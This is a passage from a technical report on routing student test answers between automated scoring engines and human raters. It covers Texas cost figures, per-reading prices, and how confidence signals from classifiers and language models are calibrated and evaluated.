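The ratio depends on the assumption that people would read every answer if there were no engine. Texas gives a 0 by rule, without a human reading, to blank answers, refusals, very short answers and essays that mostly copy the passage. These are about 2% of short answers and 10% of essays. If the state kept those rules under all-human scoring, the total would be 13.7 million readings and the ratio 3.3. The ratio also depends on counting answers that the engine flags as unusual like any others, although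 they go to expert raters. If one expert reading were enough for each of these, the hybrid would need 3.98 million readings and the ratio would be 3.6.

Expert resolution barely affects the ratio. If experts settle 15.2% of the double-scored short answers and, say, 5% of essays, both counts rise by about 3% and the ratio stays at 3.5. The actual second-reading rate may have been slightly below 25%, but that doesn't matter either. In the random check sample, 22% of short answers (139,186 of 629,485) had two human scores.

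The agency's own estimate is higher. A spokesperson told Menchaca in 2026 that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers. That would be expected if people scored between a fifth and a quarter of the answers. The state planned for about a quarter, and 28% reached raters in spring 2024. The number of scorers may not be proportional to the number of readings, because it also depends on how quickly the state wants results and how long each answer takes to read. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that the agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023, when people scored everything, and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. That is a ratio of at least three, which is closer to the ratio of readings.

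### What one reading costs

Published prices are scarce and old, because scoring companies sell to states through contracts and treat their prices as confidential. Topol and colleagues promised anonymity to the companies that replied to them, and also used three bids for a Michigan contract. Dronen, Foltz and Habermehl worked at Pearson, a large testing company, when they wrote *Effective sampling for large-scale automated writing evaluation systems* (2014). Recent prices are available for machine scores. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) scored 1,000 American school essays with 18 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, and gave prices for 11 of the models.

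| What the programme buys | Price per answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading, all lengths | $0.60 to $1.75 | Topol and colleagues |
| Human reading, long essay | $1.25 to $1.75 | Topol and colleagues |
| Human scoring of an essay | $3 to $6 | Dronen and colleagues |
| Engine fee, Michigan bids | $0.10 to $0.35 | Topol and colleagues |
| Language model, essay | $0.0001 to $0.0072 | Rangel and Davalos |

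The two essay prices may not be directly comparable. Two readings and an expert's resolution would raise the lower range to between $2.09 and $2.92, so Pearson's $3 may cover more than one reading. It may also reflect small batches, since setting up a scoring project costs about the same for a few hundred essays as for many thousands.

At the 2014 prices of $0.60 per short-answer reading and $1.25 to $1.75 per essay reading, the Texas readings would cost $12.9 million to $16.1 million with all-human scoring and $3.7 million to $4.6 million with the hybrid, a difference of $9.2 million to $11.5 million. The agency puts the saving at $15 million to $20 million a year, which would be $1.44 to $1.92 for each of the 10.4 million readings the hybrid avoided.

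That is probably too high, because the agency's saving covers more tests. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that the state would otherwise spend the same $15 million to $20 million on human scorers for reading, writing, science and social studies. The extra tests and a decade of wage growth could easily explain the gap between the agency's figure and the one at 2014 prices. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, and prices this old can't be expected to give a closer match.

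### What a language-model score costs

Language-model providers charge by the token, a piece of a word. Kimi-K2.6, the most expensive of the models that Rangel and Davalos priced, cost 0.72 cents per essay. It took in 1,304 tokens per essay at $0.65 per million and produced 1,862 at $3.41 per million. Most of that cost was for the reasoning the model wrote before it gave a score. Gemma-4-31B produced only 62 tokens per essay and cost 0.03 cents. A higher price did not reliably mean better scores, since Gemma-4-31B agreed with the human raters more closely (QWK 0.58) than Kimi-K2.6 did (0.49).

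Even the most expensive of these scores costs less than a hundredth of the $1.25 for a human reading. Some ways of estimating confidence ask a model to score the same answer several times, but ten scores from Kimi-K2.6 would cost about 7 cents. These list prices cover only computing, and a testing company would charge more to cover security, validation and monitoring.

When machine scoring is cheaper, human readings make up a larger share of the total cost. Topol and colleagues calculated the cost of scoring one long essay question for 500,000 students, with people reading a quarter of the essays. In their cheapest case the total was $321,664, including $160,000 for human readings and $125,000 for the scoring engine's fee of 25 cents per essay. Using Kimi-K2.6 at list price instead of that engine would cost $3,600. The total would fall to about $200,000, and the share spent on human readings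 would rise from half to 80%.

The low price doesn't help if the scores aren't good enough to accept. None of the open-weight models reached the QWK of 0.70 that testing companies commonly require, and the best reached 0.60. Two closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, scored above 0.70, but only on 50 essays, too few to rank the models reliably. A programme can usually safely accept fewer scores from an engine that agrees less well with people, and the extra human readings would quickly cost more than the programme saved on tokens. In the Texas count at $1 per reading, losing one percentage point of coverage costs about $146,000, twice as much as scoring all 9.69 million answers with Kimi-K2.6 at its price per essay.

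### Costs that stay when coverage rises

Topol and colleagues estimate that training an engine to score a five- or six-point question takes 1,500 to 2,500 human-scored papers, because the engine needs 100 to 200 examples of each score and very high and very low scores are rare. Texas collected 3,000 answers and had people score each one twice, according to The Texas Tribune. If it did that for each of the 24 questions in spring 2024, the training data took 144,000 readings, or 3.5% of the hybrid total.

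This cost returns whenever the questions change. Texas usually publishes its questions after a live test, so it must train its engine on new ones each year. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that New Hampshire had gone back to human scoring for a year because its engine had not been trained on a new set of writing questions. That year's human scores were to be used to train the engine for later years, so in effect collecting the training data took a year at zero coverage.

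A programme can train on fewer essays if it chooses them well. Dronen and colleagues put the cost of 500 training essays and 250 test essays at $2,250 to $4,500 per question. They compared random training samples with samples picked by an algorithm that favours essays with unusual measured features, such as very short or very complex ones. About 50 chosen essays usually trained a model as well as 100 random ones, which saves $150 to $300 per question at their prices. This method can't reduce the number of test essays, which must be typical to measure the engine's accuracy on ordinary answers. The comparison stopped at 100 essays, so it is unknown whether 250 chosen essays could replace 500 random ones.

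Language models may need even fewer human-scored essays. Rangel and Davalos used 100 to convert the average score of their three best models, combined with essay length, to the human scale. QWK on the remaining essays rose to 0.76, slightly above the 0.745 between two human raters on the same collection. But they advise against using length as a scoring feature when the results have consequences, and without it QWK reached only 0.62 with the same 100 essays.

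Texas sent a random check sample of 634,980 short answers and 291,526 essays to human raters. Under the second-reading rules, the sample took about 1.38 million readings, a third of the hybrid total. Texas would have paid for those readings even if the engine had been good enough that no other answer needed a human rater.

The sample could be much smaller if it were used only to measure agreement, because precision depends on the number of answers sampled and hardly at all on the share sampled. Estimating an 80% agreement rate to within one percentage point takes about 6,150 answers, while Texas sampled roughly 40,000 per short-answer question. Sampling only 6,150 for each question would have saved about 900,000 readings, after allowing for sampled answers that the engine would have flagged anyway. But Texas also uses the sample to compare groups of students, and it used 231,781 of the sampled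 answers to retrain the engine during the testing season. In a small programme, the sample can be too small, since a tenth of 1,000 answers is 100, enough to measure agreement only to within about eight percentage points.

**Recruiting and training raters.** Data Recognition Corporation hires educators, writers and other professionals near its scoring centres and trains them for each project, according to its *Handscoring Requirements and Process*. If training a rater on one question takes four hours at $20 an hour, it adds 8 cents to each reading when the rater reads 1,000 answers, and 27 cents when routing cuts that to 300. Hiring fewer raters avoids the increase, as Texas did, but each question still needs its own anchor answers, practice sets and supervisors. One company quoted Topol and colleagues $3,750 per question for the panel that picks sample answers for each score point. Spread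 over the 400,000 answers to a typical Texas question, that is about a cent per answer. For a question with 1,000 answers, of which 300 go to raters, it is $12.50 per answer sent to raters.

Human scoring also takes time. The New Jersey Department of Education's *2026 NJSLA A and NJGPA A Standard Setting presentation* (2026) attributes that year's late results partly to extensive hand scoring of writing and partly to setting new pass marks. The department expected to return the spring 2027 results almost two months earlier than in previous years.

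Because of these fixed costs, an engine saves money only if each question gets enough answers. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), a review of the US national assessment, puts the usual break-even point at around 30,000 answers per question. The formula gives a similar figure at 2014 prices. With a $5,000 fee to train the engine, 35 cents per machine score, 60-cent human readings and otherwise the same assumptions as in the 100,000-student example, each answer saves about 21 cents and the engine breaks even after roughly 36,000 answers. With one-cent machine scores and no training fee, it would break even after about 4,400 answers.

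The national assessment tests only a sample of students, so a question collects between 8,000 and 120,000 answers over its lifetime. Its managers planned to use an automated scoring engine for about 70% of the hand-scored reading questions and 40% of the mathematics ones, and to have people score 5% to 10% of answers as a check. They expected to save $1.25 million a year, or 0.7% of the budget, after investing $2.5 million in online testing and automated scoring.

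### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the Texas count at $1 per reading and changes one input at a time. The first row excludes the engine's cost, which the last two rows show separately.

| Change | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (72% coverage) | $4.13 million | |
| Coverage of 82% | $2.67 million | −35% |
| Coverage of 62% | $5.59 million | +35% |
| No second reading of short answers | $3.68 million | −11% |
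| Second reading of every short answer | $5.48 million | +33% |
| Second reading of a quarter of essays instead of all | $3.42 million | −17% |
| $0.60 per reading | $2.48 million | −40% |
| $1.75 per reading | $7.22 million | +75% |
| Add a language model at 0.72 cents per answer | $4.20 million | +2% |
| Add an engine fee of 35 cents per answer | $7.52 million | +82% |

The price of a reading has the widest documented range of the inputs, and it determines how many dollars routing saves. It barely affects the ratio of all-human to hybrid scoring costs, because it applies to both. The second-reading rate matters less, unless a programme starts double-scoring everything. Coverage has the largest effect of the inputs a programme can set.

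A higher price per reading also raises coverage, because it lowers the threshold. At $1.75 per reading, a programme that follows the cost rule would defer fewer answers, so its bill would rise by less than 75%.

Higher coverage also adds scoring errors. Raising coverage in Texas by ten percentage points would keep about 969,000 more machine scores and save $1.46 million, or $1.51 per answer. If the engine made 20 more errors than raters would on every 100 of those answers, the state would save about $7.50 for each additional wrong score.

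## Where the confidence estimate comes from and how good it is

The savings in the previous section depend on coverage, which depends on how well confidence separates right scores from wrong ones. A classifier produces a confidence value when it scores an answer. There are several ways to get one from a language model, and they can give very different values for the same answer.

### Expected calibration error

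Researchers usually report calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of right scores in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose an engine scores 100 answers. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and scores 80% of those correctly, and it gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.7 and scores 70% of those correctly. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.06. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10.

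ECE does not measure whether an engine gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. "Flat", the invented engine that reports 0.80 for every answer and is right on 80% of them, has an ECE of 0.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right score and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The engine with 60 answers at 0.9 and 40 at 0.7 is right on 76 of them. Its Brier score is 0.186, slightly worse than the 0.182 it would get by reporting 0.76 for every answer. Correcting its 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the score to 0.180. A confidence measure that ranks answers usefully can therefore have a worse Brier score than one that gives every answer the same confidence, until someone corrects its calibration.

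### The classifier's own probabilities

The simplest confidence value is the classifier's largest softmax probability, which was 0.55 for the answer about Marta and the lighthouse.

These probabilities tend to be too high in large neural networks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer image classifier. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its probabilities. A scoring engine that has learned its few thousand training answers almost perfectly could become overconfident in the same way.

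Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every raw number by a constant *T* before the softmax. Researchers choose *T* using scored answers kept out of training. With *T* = 2, Marta's raw numbers of −0.5, 1.4 and 1.0 become −0.25, 0.7 and 0.5, and the probabilities change from 0.08, 0.55 and 0.37 to 0.18, 0.45 and 0.37. The engine still gives the answer a 1, but with less confidence. For the image classifier, the method reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. For a classifier of news articles, a task closer to scoring, it reduced ECE from 8.0% to 4.1%.

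On a scale with three or more score points, temperature scaling can also change how answers rank by confidence. An answer with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 starts with higher confidence than one with 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. With *T* = 2, their confidence values become 0.46 and 0.51, which reverses the order. A different answer could then go to a human rater under the same budget.

Platt scaling fits a curve to a single number:

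corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*az* + *b*))

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to answers with known outcomes. If *z* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), then *a* = 0.97 and *b* = −1.51 correct the confidence of "Ranker", the invented engine from earlier in the report, from 0.99 to 0.95 and from 0.90 to 0.65. Isotonic regression is a more flexible alternative that fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises.

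These corrections need few labelled examples but work only in the setting the examples came from. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested them on language models answering maths questions and found that 50 examples were enough to reduce ECE substantially. Harder question sets needed fewer examples because they contain more errors to learn from. An engine that is right 95% of the time would make only two or three errors on 50 answers. When a correction fitted to Qwen3-4B was applied to Llama-3.1-8B on the same question set, ECE rose by 0.46 with isotonic regression and 0.66 with Platt scaling. A programme should therefore expect to recalibrate when it changes its engine, and probably also when it changes its questions.

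Classifiers allow other measures too. Funayama and colleagues tested the trust score, which compares an answer with the training answers. If *d*ₚ is the distance to the nearest training answers that have the predicted score and *d*꜀ the distance to the nearest ones with a different score, then

trust score = *d*꜀ ÷ (*d*ₚ + *d*꜀)

An answer at distance 2 from answers scored 1 and distance 3 from those with any other score would get a confidence of 0.6 for a predicted score of 1. For engines that predict a decimal, confidence came from Gaussian process regression, which estimates a variance along with each score. A large variance means low confidence.

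### A second model that predicts whether the score is right

A programme can also train a separate model on answers that both the engine and people have scored. Its target is whether the two scores match, and its output is the probability that they do:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*))

The *x* values describe the answer or the engine's behaviour, and training sets the weights. Texas uses a model of this type. A match can be defined by the decision the score is used to make. For example, in *Enhancing Marker Scoring Accuracy through Ordinal Confidence Modelling in Educational Assessments*, Chakravarty, Brenchley and colleagues predict whether an essay score puts a language learner at the right level of the CEFR, the European scale of language proficiency.

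*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, by Alves and Vermeersch, compares trained predictors with untrained signals, though on factual question answering rather than scoring. The language model was Gemma-2-2b, a small open model that answered 81% of the questions correctly. One predictor, the "head", used the model's internal state after the model had written its answer. Others used only the text of the passage, question and answer, so they can also be used with commercial models whose internals are private.

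| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on the internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% |
| Best text-only predictor | 0.80 | 0.30 | 22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% |
| Separate call asking the model to judge its answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% |

The two methods that are worst at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones have the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), because their confidence values cluster near the model's overall accuracy. Stated confidence took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers. Platt scaling reduced the head's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing its AUROC. The text-only predictor and the token probability have the same AUROC but different coverage, because AUROC averages over all thresholds while coverage at a 95% target depends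 only on the most confident answers.

Alves and Vermeersch trained the head on about 75,000 graded answers. Texas collects 3,000 per question, so a testing programme may not be able to train an equally good one.

### Confidence from a language model

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks whether an answer meets a rubric criterion, the probability of the "yes" or "no" that the model writes can serve as confidence. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, by Cong and colleagues, divides the probability of the chosen label by the total for all permitted labels:

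confidence = *p*(chosen label) ÷ sum of *p*(label) over all permitted labels

This number can lose its meaning when the model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning often makes the model almost certain to give a particular answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-Thinking solved 81.0% of a set of hard maths problems, and the ECE of its answer tokens was 0.190. That equals its error rate, which means that it gave practically every answer a confidence of 1. Averaging the probabilities of all the tokens, including the reasoning, reduced ECE to 0.144.

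Averaging token probability over more tokens can make the confidence estimate worse. Alves and Vermeersch found that token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when they averaged over the answer alone and 0.64 when they included the formatting and explanation around it. Tokens in a chain of reasoning can provide evidence about the answer, but tokens that only format the answer add noise.

A variant asks the model whether its answer is true and computes confidence as *p*(True) ÷ (*p*(True) + *p*(False)). Ma and colleagues found that appending this question to the original response, instead of asking it in a new prompt, reduced the extra tokens by 88% with about the same calibration.

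The prompt can ask the model to state its confidence. If the model answers with a whole number *c* from 1 to 10, then (*c* − 1) ÷ 9 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but the number often gives little information about the particular answer. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that language models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. This matters because answers to hard tasks are the ones a confidence threshold most needs to catch.

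In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each mark. They used 153 psychology assignments from three British universities and 27 versions of the prompt, which gave more than 4,000 confidence values per model.

| Model | Average confidence | Most common value | Correlation with size of error |
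|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 62, in 56% of calls | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 85, in 47% of calls | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 78, in 39% of calls | 0.113 |

A useful confidence value would have a clearly negative correlation with error, because errors should shrink as confidence rises. For Gemini and GPT the correlation was slightly positive, and for Claude it was zero. On the remaining assignments, only about a third of each model's marks were within three points of the human mark. The mark was one of 17 or 32 permitted values, so an exact match was always unlikely, and the models may have had little reason to vary their answers. Results on yes-or-no scoring are better, although *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* found that one of its three models gave nearly the same confidence value every time.

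**Agreement among repeated samples.** A language model that chooses its tokens partly at random can score the same answer several times. The confidence is the share of samples that agree:

confidence = number of samples with the reported score ÷ number of samples

If a model grades the same answer five times and four of the scores match, its confidence is 0.8. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, propose using this agreement to choose which grades people should review. Repeated grading multiplies the computing cost by the number of samples, but the previous section showed that computing costs little compared with a human reading.

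Agreement between repeated samples can reveal only errors that vary from one sample to the next. Corsi and colleagues had each of three models mark 165 assignments five times at the lowest randomness setting. The marks for an assignment typically varied by less than a point, but on the main test they differed from the human mark by an average of more than 7 points. All three models also marked weak assignments too high and strong ones too low. More randomness would have made the marks vary more, but it would not necessarily have exposed an error that a model makes every time.

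Monte Carlo dropout, another way to produce variation, switches off random parts of the network. Ma and colleagues kept the model's reasoning fixed and measured how much the probabilities of the final answer changed. For Llama-3.1-8B on the hard maths problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.152, compared with 0.622 when the average probability of the answer tokens was used as the confidence estimate. The method needs access to the model's internals, about five extra passes and a separately tuned dropout rate for each set of questions.

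### The probability-weighted score

Token probabilities can also improve the score itself, if the engine reports the probability-weighted average described earlier instead of the most likely score:

weighted score = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*v*ₖ

Here *v* is the value of each score point. Marta's student would get 0.08 × 0 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.37 × 2 = 1.29. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses this formula to score aspects of second-language essays from 0 to 9. Thelwall and Yang (2025) applied it to ChatGPT's quality scores for journal articles, using either token probabilities or percentages they asked the model to state.

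Creativity researchers have used the weighted score on the Alternative Uses Task, which asks people for unusual uses of everyday objects. *Can You Trust AI Scores?* (2026), from The Creativity Byte, a newsletter by the developer of the scoring system Ocsai, gives the example of using a paperclip to remove grout. Human experts rated this idea 2.5 out of 5. The model's top guess was 2.2, with 2.6 equally likely, and the weighted average of all its guesses was 2.5. Since 2.2 and 2.6 average 2.4, the less likely guesses must have raised the score.

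Overall, weighting raised the correlation with human judges from 0.781 to 0.812. *Know When to Trust*, the underlying paper, used over 20,000 responses from more than 2,000 people. It reports an increase to 0.823, which probably includes the effect of its third technique, combining several models. Correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall together, not whether the machine uses the same part of the scale as the judges.

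Ocsai measures confidence by the probability of its top guess, not by the weighted score. According to the newsletter, excluding low-confidence responses improved accuracy for every model tested. On such a fine scale, though, this measure can be too strict. Two guesses for the paperclip idea were equally likely, so its confidence could be at most 0.5, even though the guesses were only 0.4 points apart and either would have been close to the experts' rating. The spread of the probabilities around the weighted score would be a better guide to the likely size of the error.

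### Three signals and a hybrid

Cong and colleagues compared stated confidence, token probability and sample agreement on the same 4,562 answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection of students' short answers to science questions. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Humans had labeled 1,917 of the answers correct, and the researchers treated the other 2,645, including partly correct ones, as incorrect. The model's verdict was right on 70.4% of answers, compared with 58% for always answering "incorrect".

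The model gave its verdict at a low randomness setting. To measure sample agreement, Cong and colleagues drew further verdicts at five higher settings and calculated the share that matched the original. They used 10% of the data, about 456 answers, to calibrate the confidence values and the other 90% for testing.

They also built a hybrid that uses the human labels of similar answers. A language model turned each of the 456 calibration answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped answers with similar meanings. The labels in each group then gave a measure of how mixed it was:

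*H* = −[*q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)]

where *q* is the share of answers in the group that people marked correct. If raters marked 5 out of 10 answers correct, *H* is 1. If they marked 9 out of 10 correct, it is 0.47, and if they marked all of them the same way, it is 0. Each new answer takes the *H* of the nearest group. A high value suggests that answers like this one are hard to judge, or that small differences in wording change the verdict.

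A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted the human label from *H*, the three signals and the length of the answer. Cong and colleagues then calibrated its output with Platt scaling, and did the same for the separate signals to make the comparison fair.

| Confidence measure | Brier score | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
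| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| Sample agreement | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Hybrid without *H* | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Hybrid with *H* | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Sample agreement had the lowest ECE, but one of its bins was off by 0.28. The full hybrid had the lowest Brier score, the smallest worst-case gap and the best ranking of answers. Setting aside the 40% of answers with the lowest hybrid confidence raised accuracy on the rest from 0.704 to about 0.900. Setting aside 40% at random would have left accuracy at 0.704, and a perfect ranking would have raised it to 1, since fewer than 30% of verdicts were wrong.

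Token probability ranked worst. Using it to set aside more answers improved accuracy only slightly, and accuracy fell sharply once most answers were gone. Cong and colleagues explain that the probability reflects how firmly the model has settled on a label, not how likely the label is to be right. Another possible cause is that their formula leaves out the reasoning tokens. If the model reasoned before giving its verdict but the label probabilities came from the prompt alone, those probabilities would describe a different judgement from the one the model reported.

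The hybrid's gain may come partly from rescoring. Assuming that the accuracy figures all refer to the language model's verdicts, 90% accuracy on 60% of the answers and 70.4% overall mean that the model was right on only about 41% of the answers set aside. That is worse than chance for a yes-or-no verdict, so the random forest must often have favoured the opposite verdict. A programme could therefore correct some of these answers by switching the verdict, without paying for a human reading.

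The hybrid also had an advantage because its random forest could use the 456 labels to reorder the answers, while Platt scaling could use them only to adjust the separate signals. The calibration answers came from the same pool as the test answers, so many were probably answers to the same questions. The groups would be less informative for a new question with no scored answers.

### Seven models on three datasets

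Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested the same three types of signal more widely, using seven open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The small ones were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-20B (the model Cong and colleagues used). The large ones were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B. Each model decided whether an answer met a rubric criterion.

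SciEntsBank supplied 10,804 of the answers, and Beetle, a collection on electronics, supplied 3,559, averaging about 10 words. RiceChem supplied 8,392 long answers to four chemistry questions. Average accuracy ranged from 69% to 78% across model sizes and datasets. For sample agreement, each model scored every answer five times, and the majority verdict counted as its score.

The next table averages the results over the three datasets.

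| Models | Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Stated confidence | 0.197 | 0.584 |
| Small | Token probability | 0.226 | 0.566 |
| Small | Sample agreement | 0.240 | 0.569 |
| Large | Stated confidence | 0.142 | 0.629 |
| Large | Token probability | 0.242 | 0.640 |
| Large | Sample agreement | 0.221 | 0.551 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE for both sizes of model on all three datasets. Across all seven models, its ECE was 0.166, compared with 0.229 for sample agreement and 0.235 for token probability. GPT-OSS-120B was the best model, with an average ECE of 0.100 and an AUROC of 0.668. Changing how much it reasoned barely changed either measure.

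None of the signals ranked answers well. The best average AUROC in the table was 0.64. If at most 10% of the accepted scores could be wrong, the large models with stated confidence could accept scores for an average of 31% of answers in SciEntsBank, 17% in Beetle and 4% in RiceChem. With a 5% limit, the highest coverage for any model was 19.5%, on SciEntsBank.

Sample agreement did badly because the samples almost always agreed. All five verdicts matched on 89.5% of answers, which puts the average confidence at about 0.97, while the majority verdict was right about 74% of the time. The gap of 0.23 is almost exactly the reported ECE, so the error is mostly general overconfidence. A simple correction could remove most of it, but the confidence scores would still be poor at ranking verdicts by how likely they are to be right.

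### Why the two studies favour different signals

The studies seem to disagree about which signal is best calibrated. Cong and colleagues found that sample agreement had the lowest ECE of the three signals, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that stated confidence did. The most likely explanation is that Cong and colleagues rescaled every signal before comparing them, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the raw values.

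Raw ECE depends mostly on how close a signal's average is to the model's accuracy. A model that gave every answer a stated confidence of 8 out of 10, or 0.78 after conversion, would be nearly perfectly calibrated if it was right 78% of the time, as the large models were on SciEntsBank. GPT-OSS-120B's stated confidence did cluster between 0.7 and 0.9. Rescaling removes this advantage, and ECE then depends mainly on how informative the values are about individual answers.

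Differences in method and models may also explain the conflicting results on token probability. In Cong and colleagues' study, it was the worst method for ranking answers. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study, it ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did for large models, although its raw calibration was poor. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the probability of the verdict that the model actually wrote, and added up the probabilities of spellings such as "yes" and "Yes". Cong and colleagues' version would have been weaker if their label probabilities came from a separate judgement without reasoning. The difference may also come from the models, since token probability ranked answers less well than stated confidence for the small models in both studies.

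The studies also sampled differently. Cong and colleagues varied the randomness setting up to 1.0, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues kept it between 0.6 and 0.7, which probably made the latter's samples vary less. Neither study tested these choices separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

A programme with some human-scored answers can correct the calibration itself, so it should choose the signal that ranks best. A programme with none has more reason to use stated confidence, but it couldn't check whether its model gives nearly the same value to every answer, as the models Corsi and colleagues tested did.

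### From a benchmark to a testing programme

Comparisons like these can show which signal ranks answers best on a particular collection and how closely confidence matches accuracy there. They can't show how much money a programme would save or how many errors would remain, because they treat the human label as the truth and don't include the raters who would score the deferred answers.

Suppose a programme gets the hybrid's result, with 60 of every 100 machine scores accepted and 6 of those wrong. If raters get 10% of answers wrong, whether deferred or not, the 40 deferred answers add 4 errors. The total of 10 is the same as if raters had scored every answer, with 40% of the readings. But if raters get 15% of the deferred answers wrong and their overall error rate is still 10%, the total rises to 12. Neither study measured rater accuracy, so a programme can't determine from their results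 which case applies.

The threshold may not work on new questions either. Alves and Vermeersch trained their head on two sets of questions and applied it unchanged to six others, on which the language model was right 65% of the time instead of 81%. The head still ranked answers better than any other method, with an AUROC of 0.83 over all the new answers. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. With a new threshold chosen on the new questions to keep accuracy at 95%, coverage fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, so people would have to read 79% of the answers instead of 38%.

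## Replaying the rule on answers already scored

AUROC and calibration error describe a confidence signal, but they don't show how a threshold would affect the final scores. To find out, researchers can apply the rule to answers that people have already scored. For each answer the rule defers, they use the existing human score. They then count how many machine scores were kept and compare the final scores with the human ones. No one has to read the answers again, so researchers can try a hundred thresholds in a few seconds.

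### Why a replay flatters routing

The stored human score has two uses in a replay. It replaces the engine's score on every deferred answer, and it is also the standard for judging the final scores. A deferred answer therefore always counts as right, and even a rule that defers answers at random seems to work. If the engine is right on a share *a* of the answers and the rule defers a random share *b*, the final accuracy is

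accuracy = *a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

Singla and colleagues' 2021 replay of an oral proficiency test included a rule that picks answers for human scoring at random. Each candidate gives six spoken answers and receives an overall score. One of their engines gave 66% of candidates the right overall score. The formula, which is only approximate for overall scores, predicts that this rises to 80% if people score a random 40% of the answers and to 93% if they score 80%. The actual figures in the replay were 78% and 93%.

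An independent rater would match the stored score only as often as two raters agree. If raters agreed 80% of the time, deferring a random 40% of the answers would raise the measured accuracy from 66% to about 72%, less than half the gain the formula predicts.

A replay treats the stored human score as correct, so every deferred answer counts as error-free. This does little harm when researchers compare two ways of choosing which answers to defer, because both get the same advantage, but it is misleading when they compare the errors left after routing with the errors that real raters make. A replay can also overstate errors. If the stored score is wrong and the engine's is right, the accepted engine score counts as an error. Nor can a replay show whether raters would score differently if they read only answers the engine was unsure about.

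### Early replays

*Work Smart* (Mieskes and Padó, 2018) used agreement among three simple classifiers as a measure of confidence. The classifiers graded short answers from seven collections, five in English and two in German. Each classifier learned only from other questions, so every question it graded was new to it, as it would be in a teacher's weekly quiz. When all three agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong, they were mistaken 4% to 25% of the time, depending on the collection. When one disagreed, the majority was mistaken 32% to 43% of the time.

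One of the collections was ASAP, a public set of 8,182 answers that two people had graded. With five possible grades, the three classifiers agreed on 61% of the answers. Sending the other 39% to people left 11% of all answers with a wrong grade. The two human graders differed on 12.8% of answers, so routing seems to do better than a human grader while saving 61% of the work.

The 11% assumes that people make no errors on the answers they review. If they differed from the stored grade as often there as elsewhere, another 5% of all answers would be wrong, for a total of 16%. Routing would then be worse than a single human grader, and the gap would widen if people found the disputed answers harder to grade. Mieskes and Padó state this assumption and leave users to adjust the results for their own error rate. The 11% is also a share of all answers, and among the accepted ones, 18% had the wrong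 grade.

Many of these errors were small. In a more lenient version, a grade counted as right if it was within one step of the human grade, and people reviewed an answer only if the classifiers were more than one step apart. They had to read 25% of the ASAP answers, and 7% of all answers still had a wrong grade.

Funayama and colleagues went further in 2020 and counted only errors large enough to be unacceptable. They called these critical scoring errors. A score *ŝ* is a critical error if its distance from the human score *s* is at least a fixed fraction λ of the maximum score *N*:

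|*s* − *ŝ*| ≥ λ*N*

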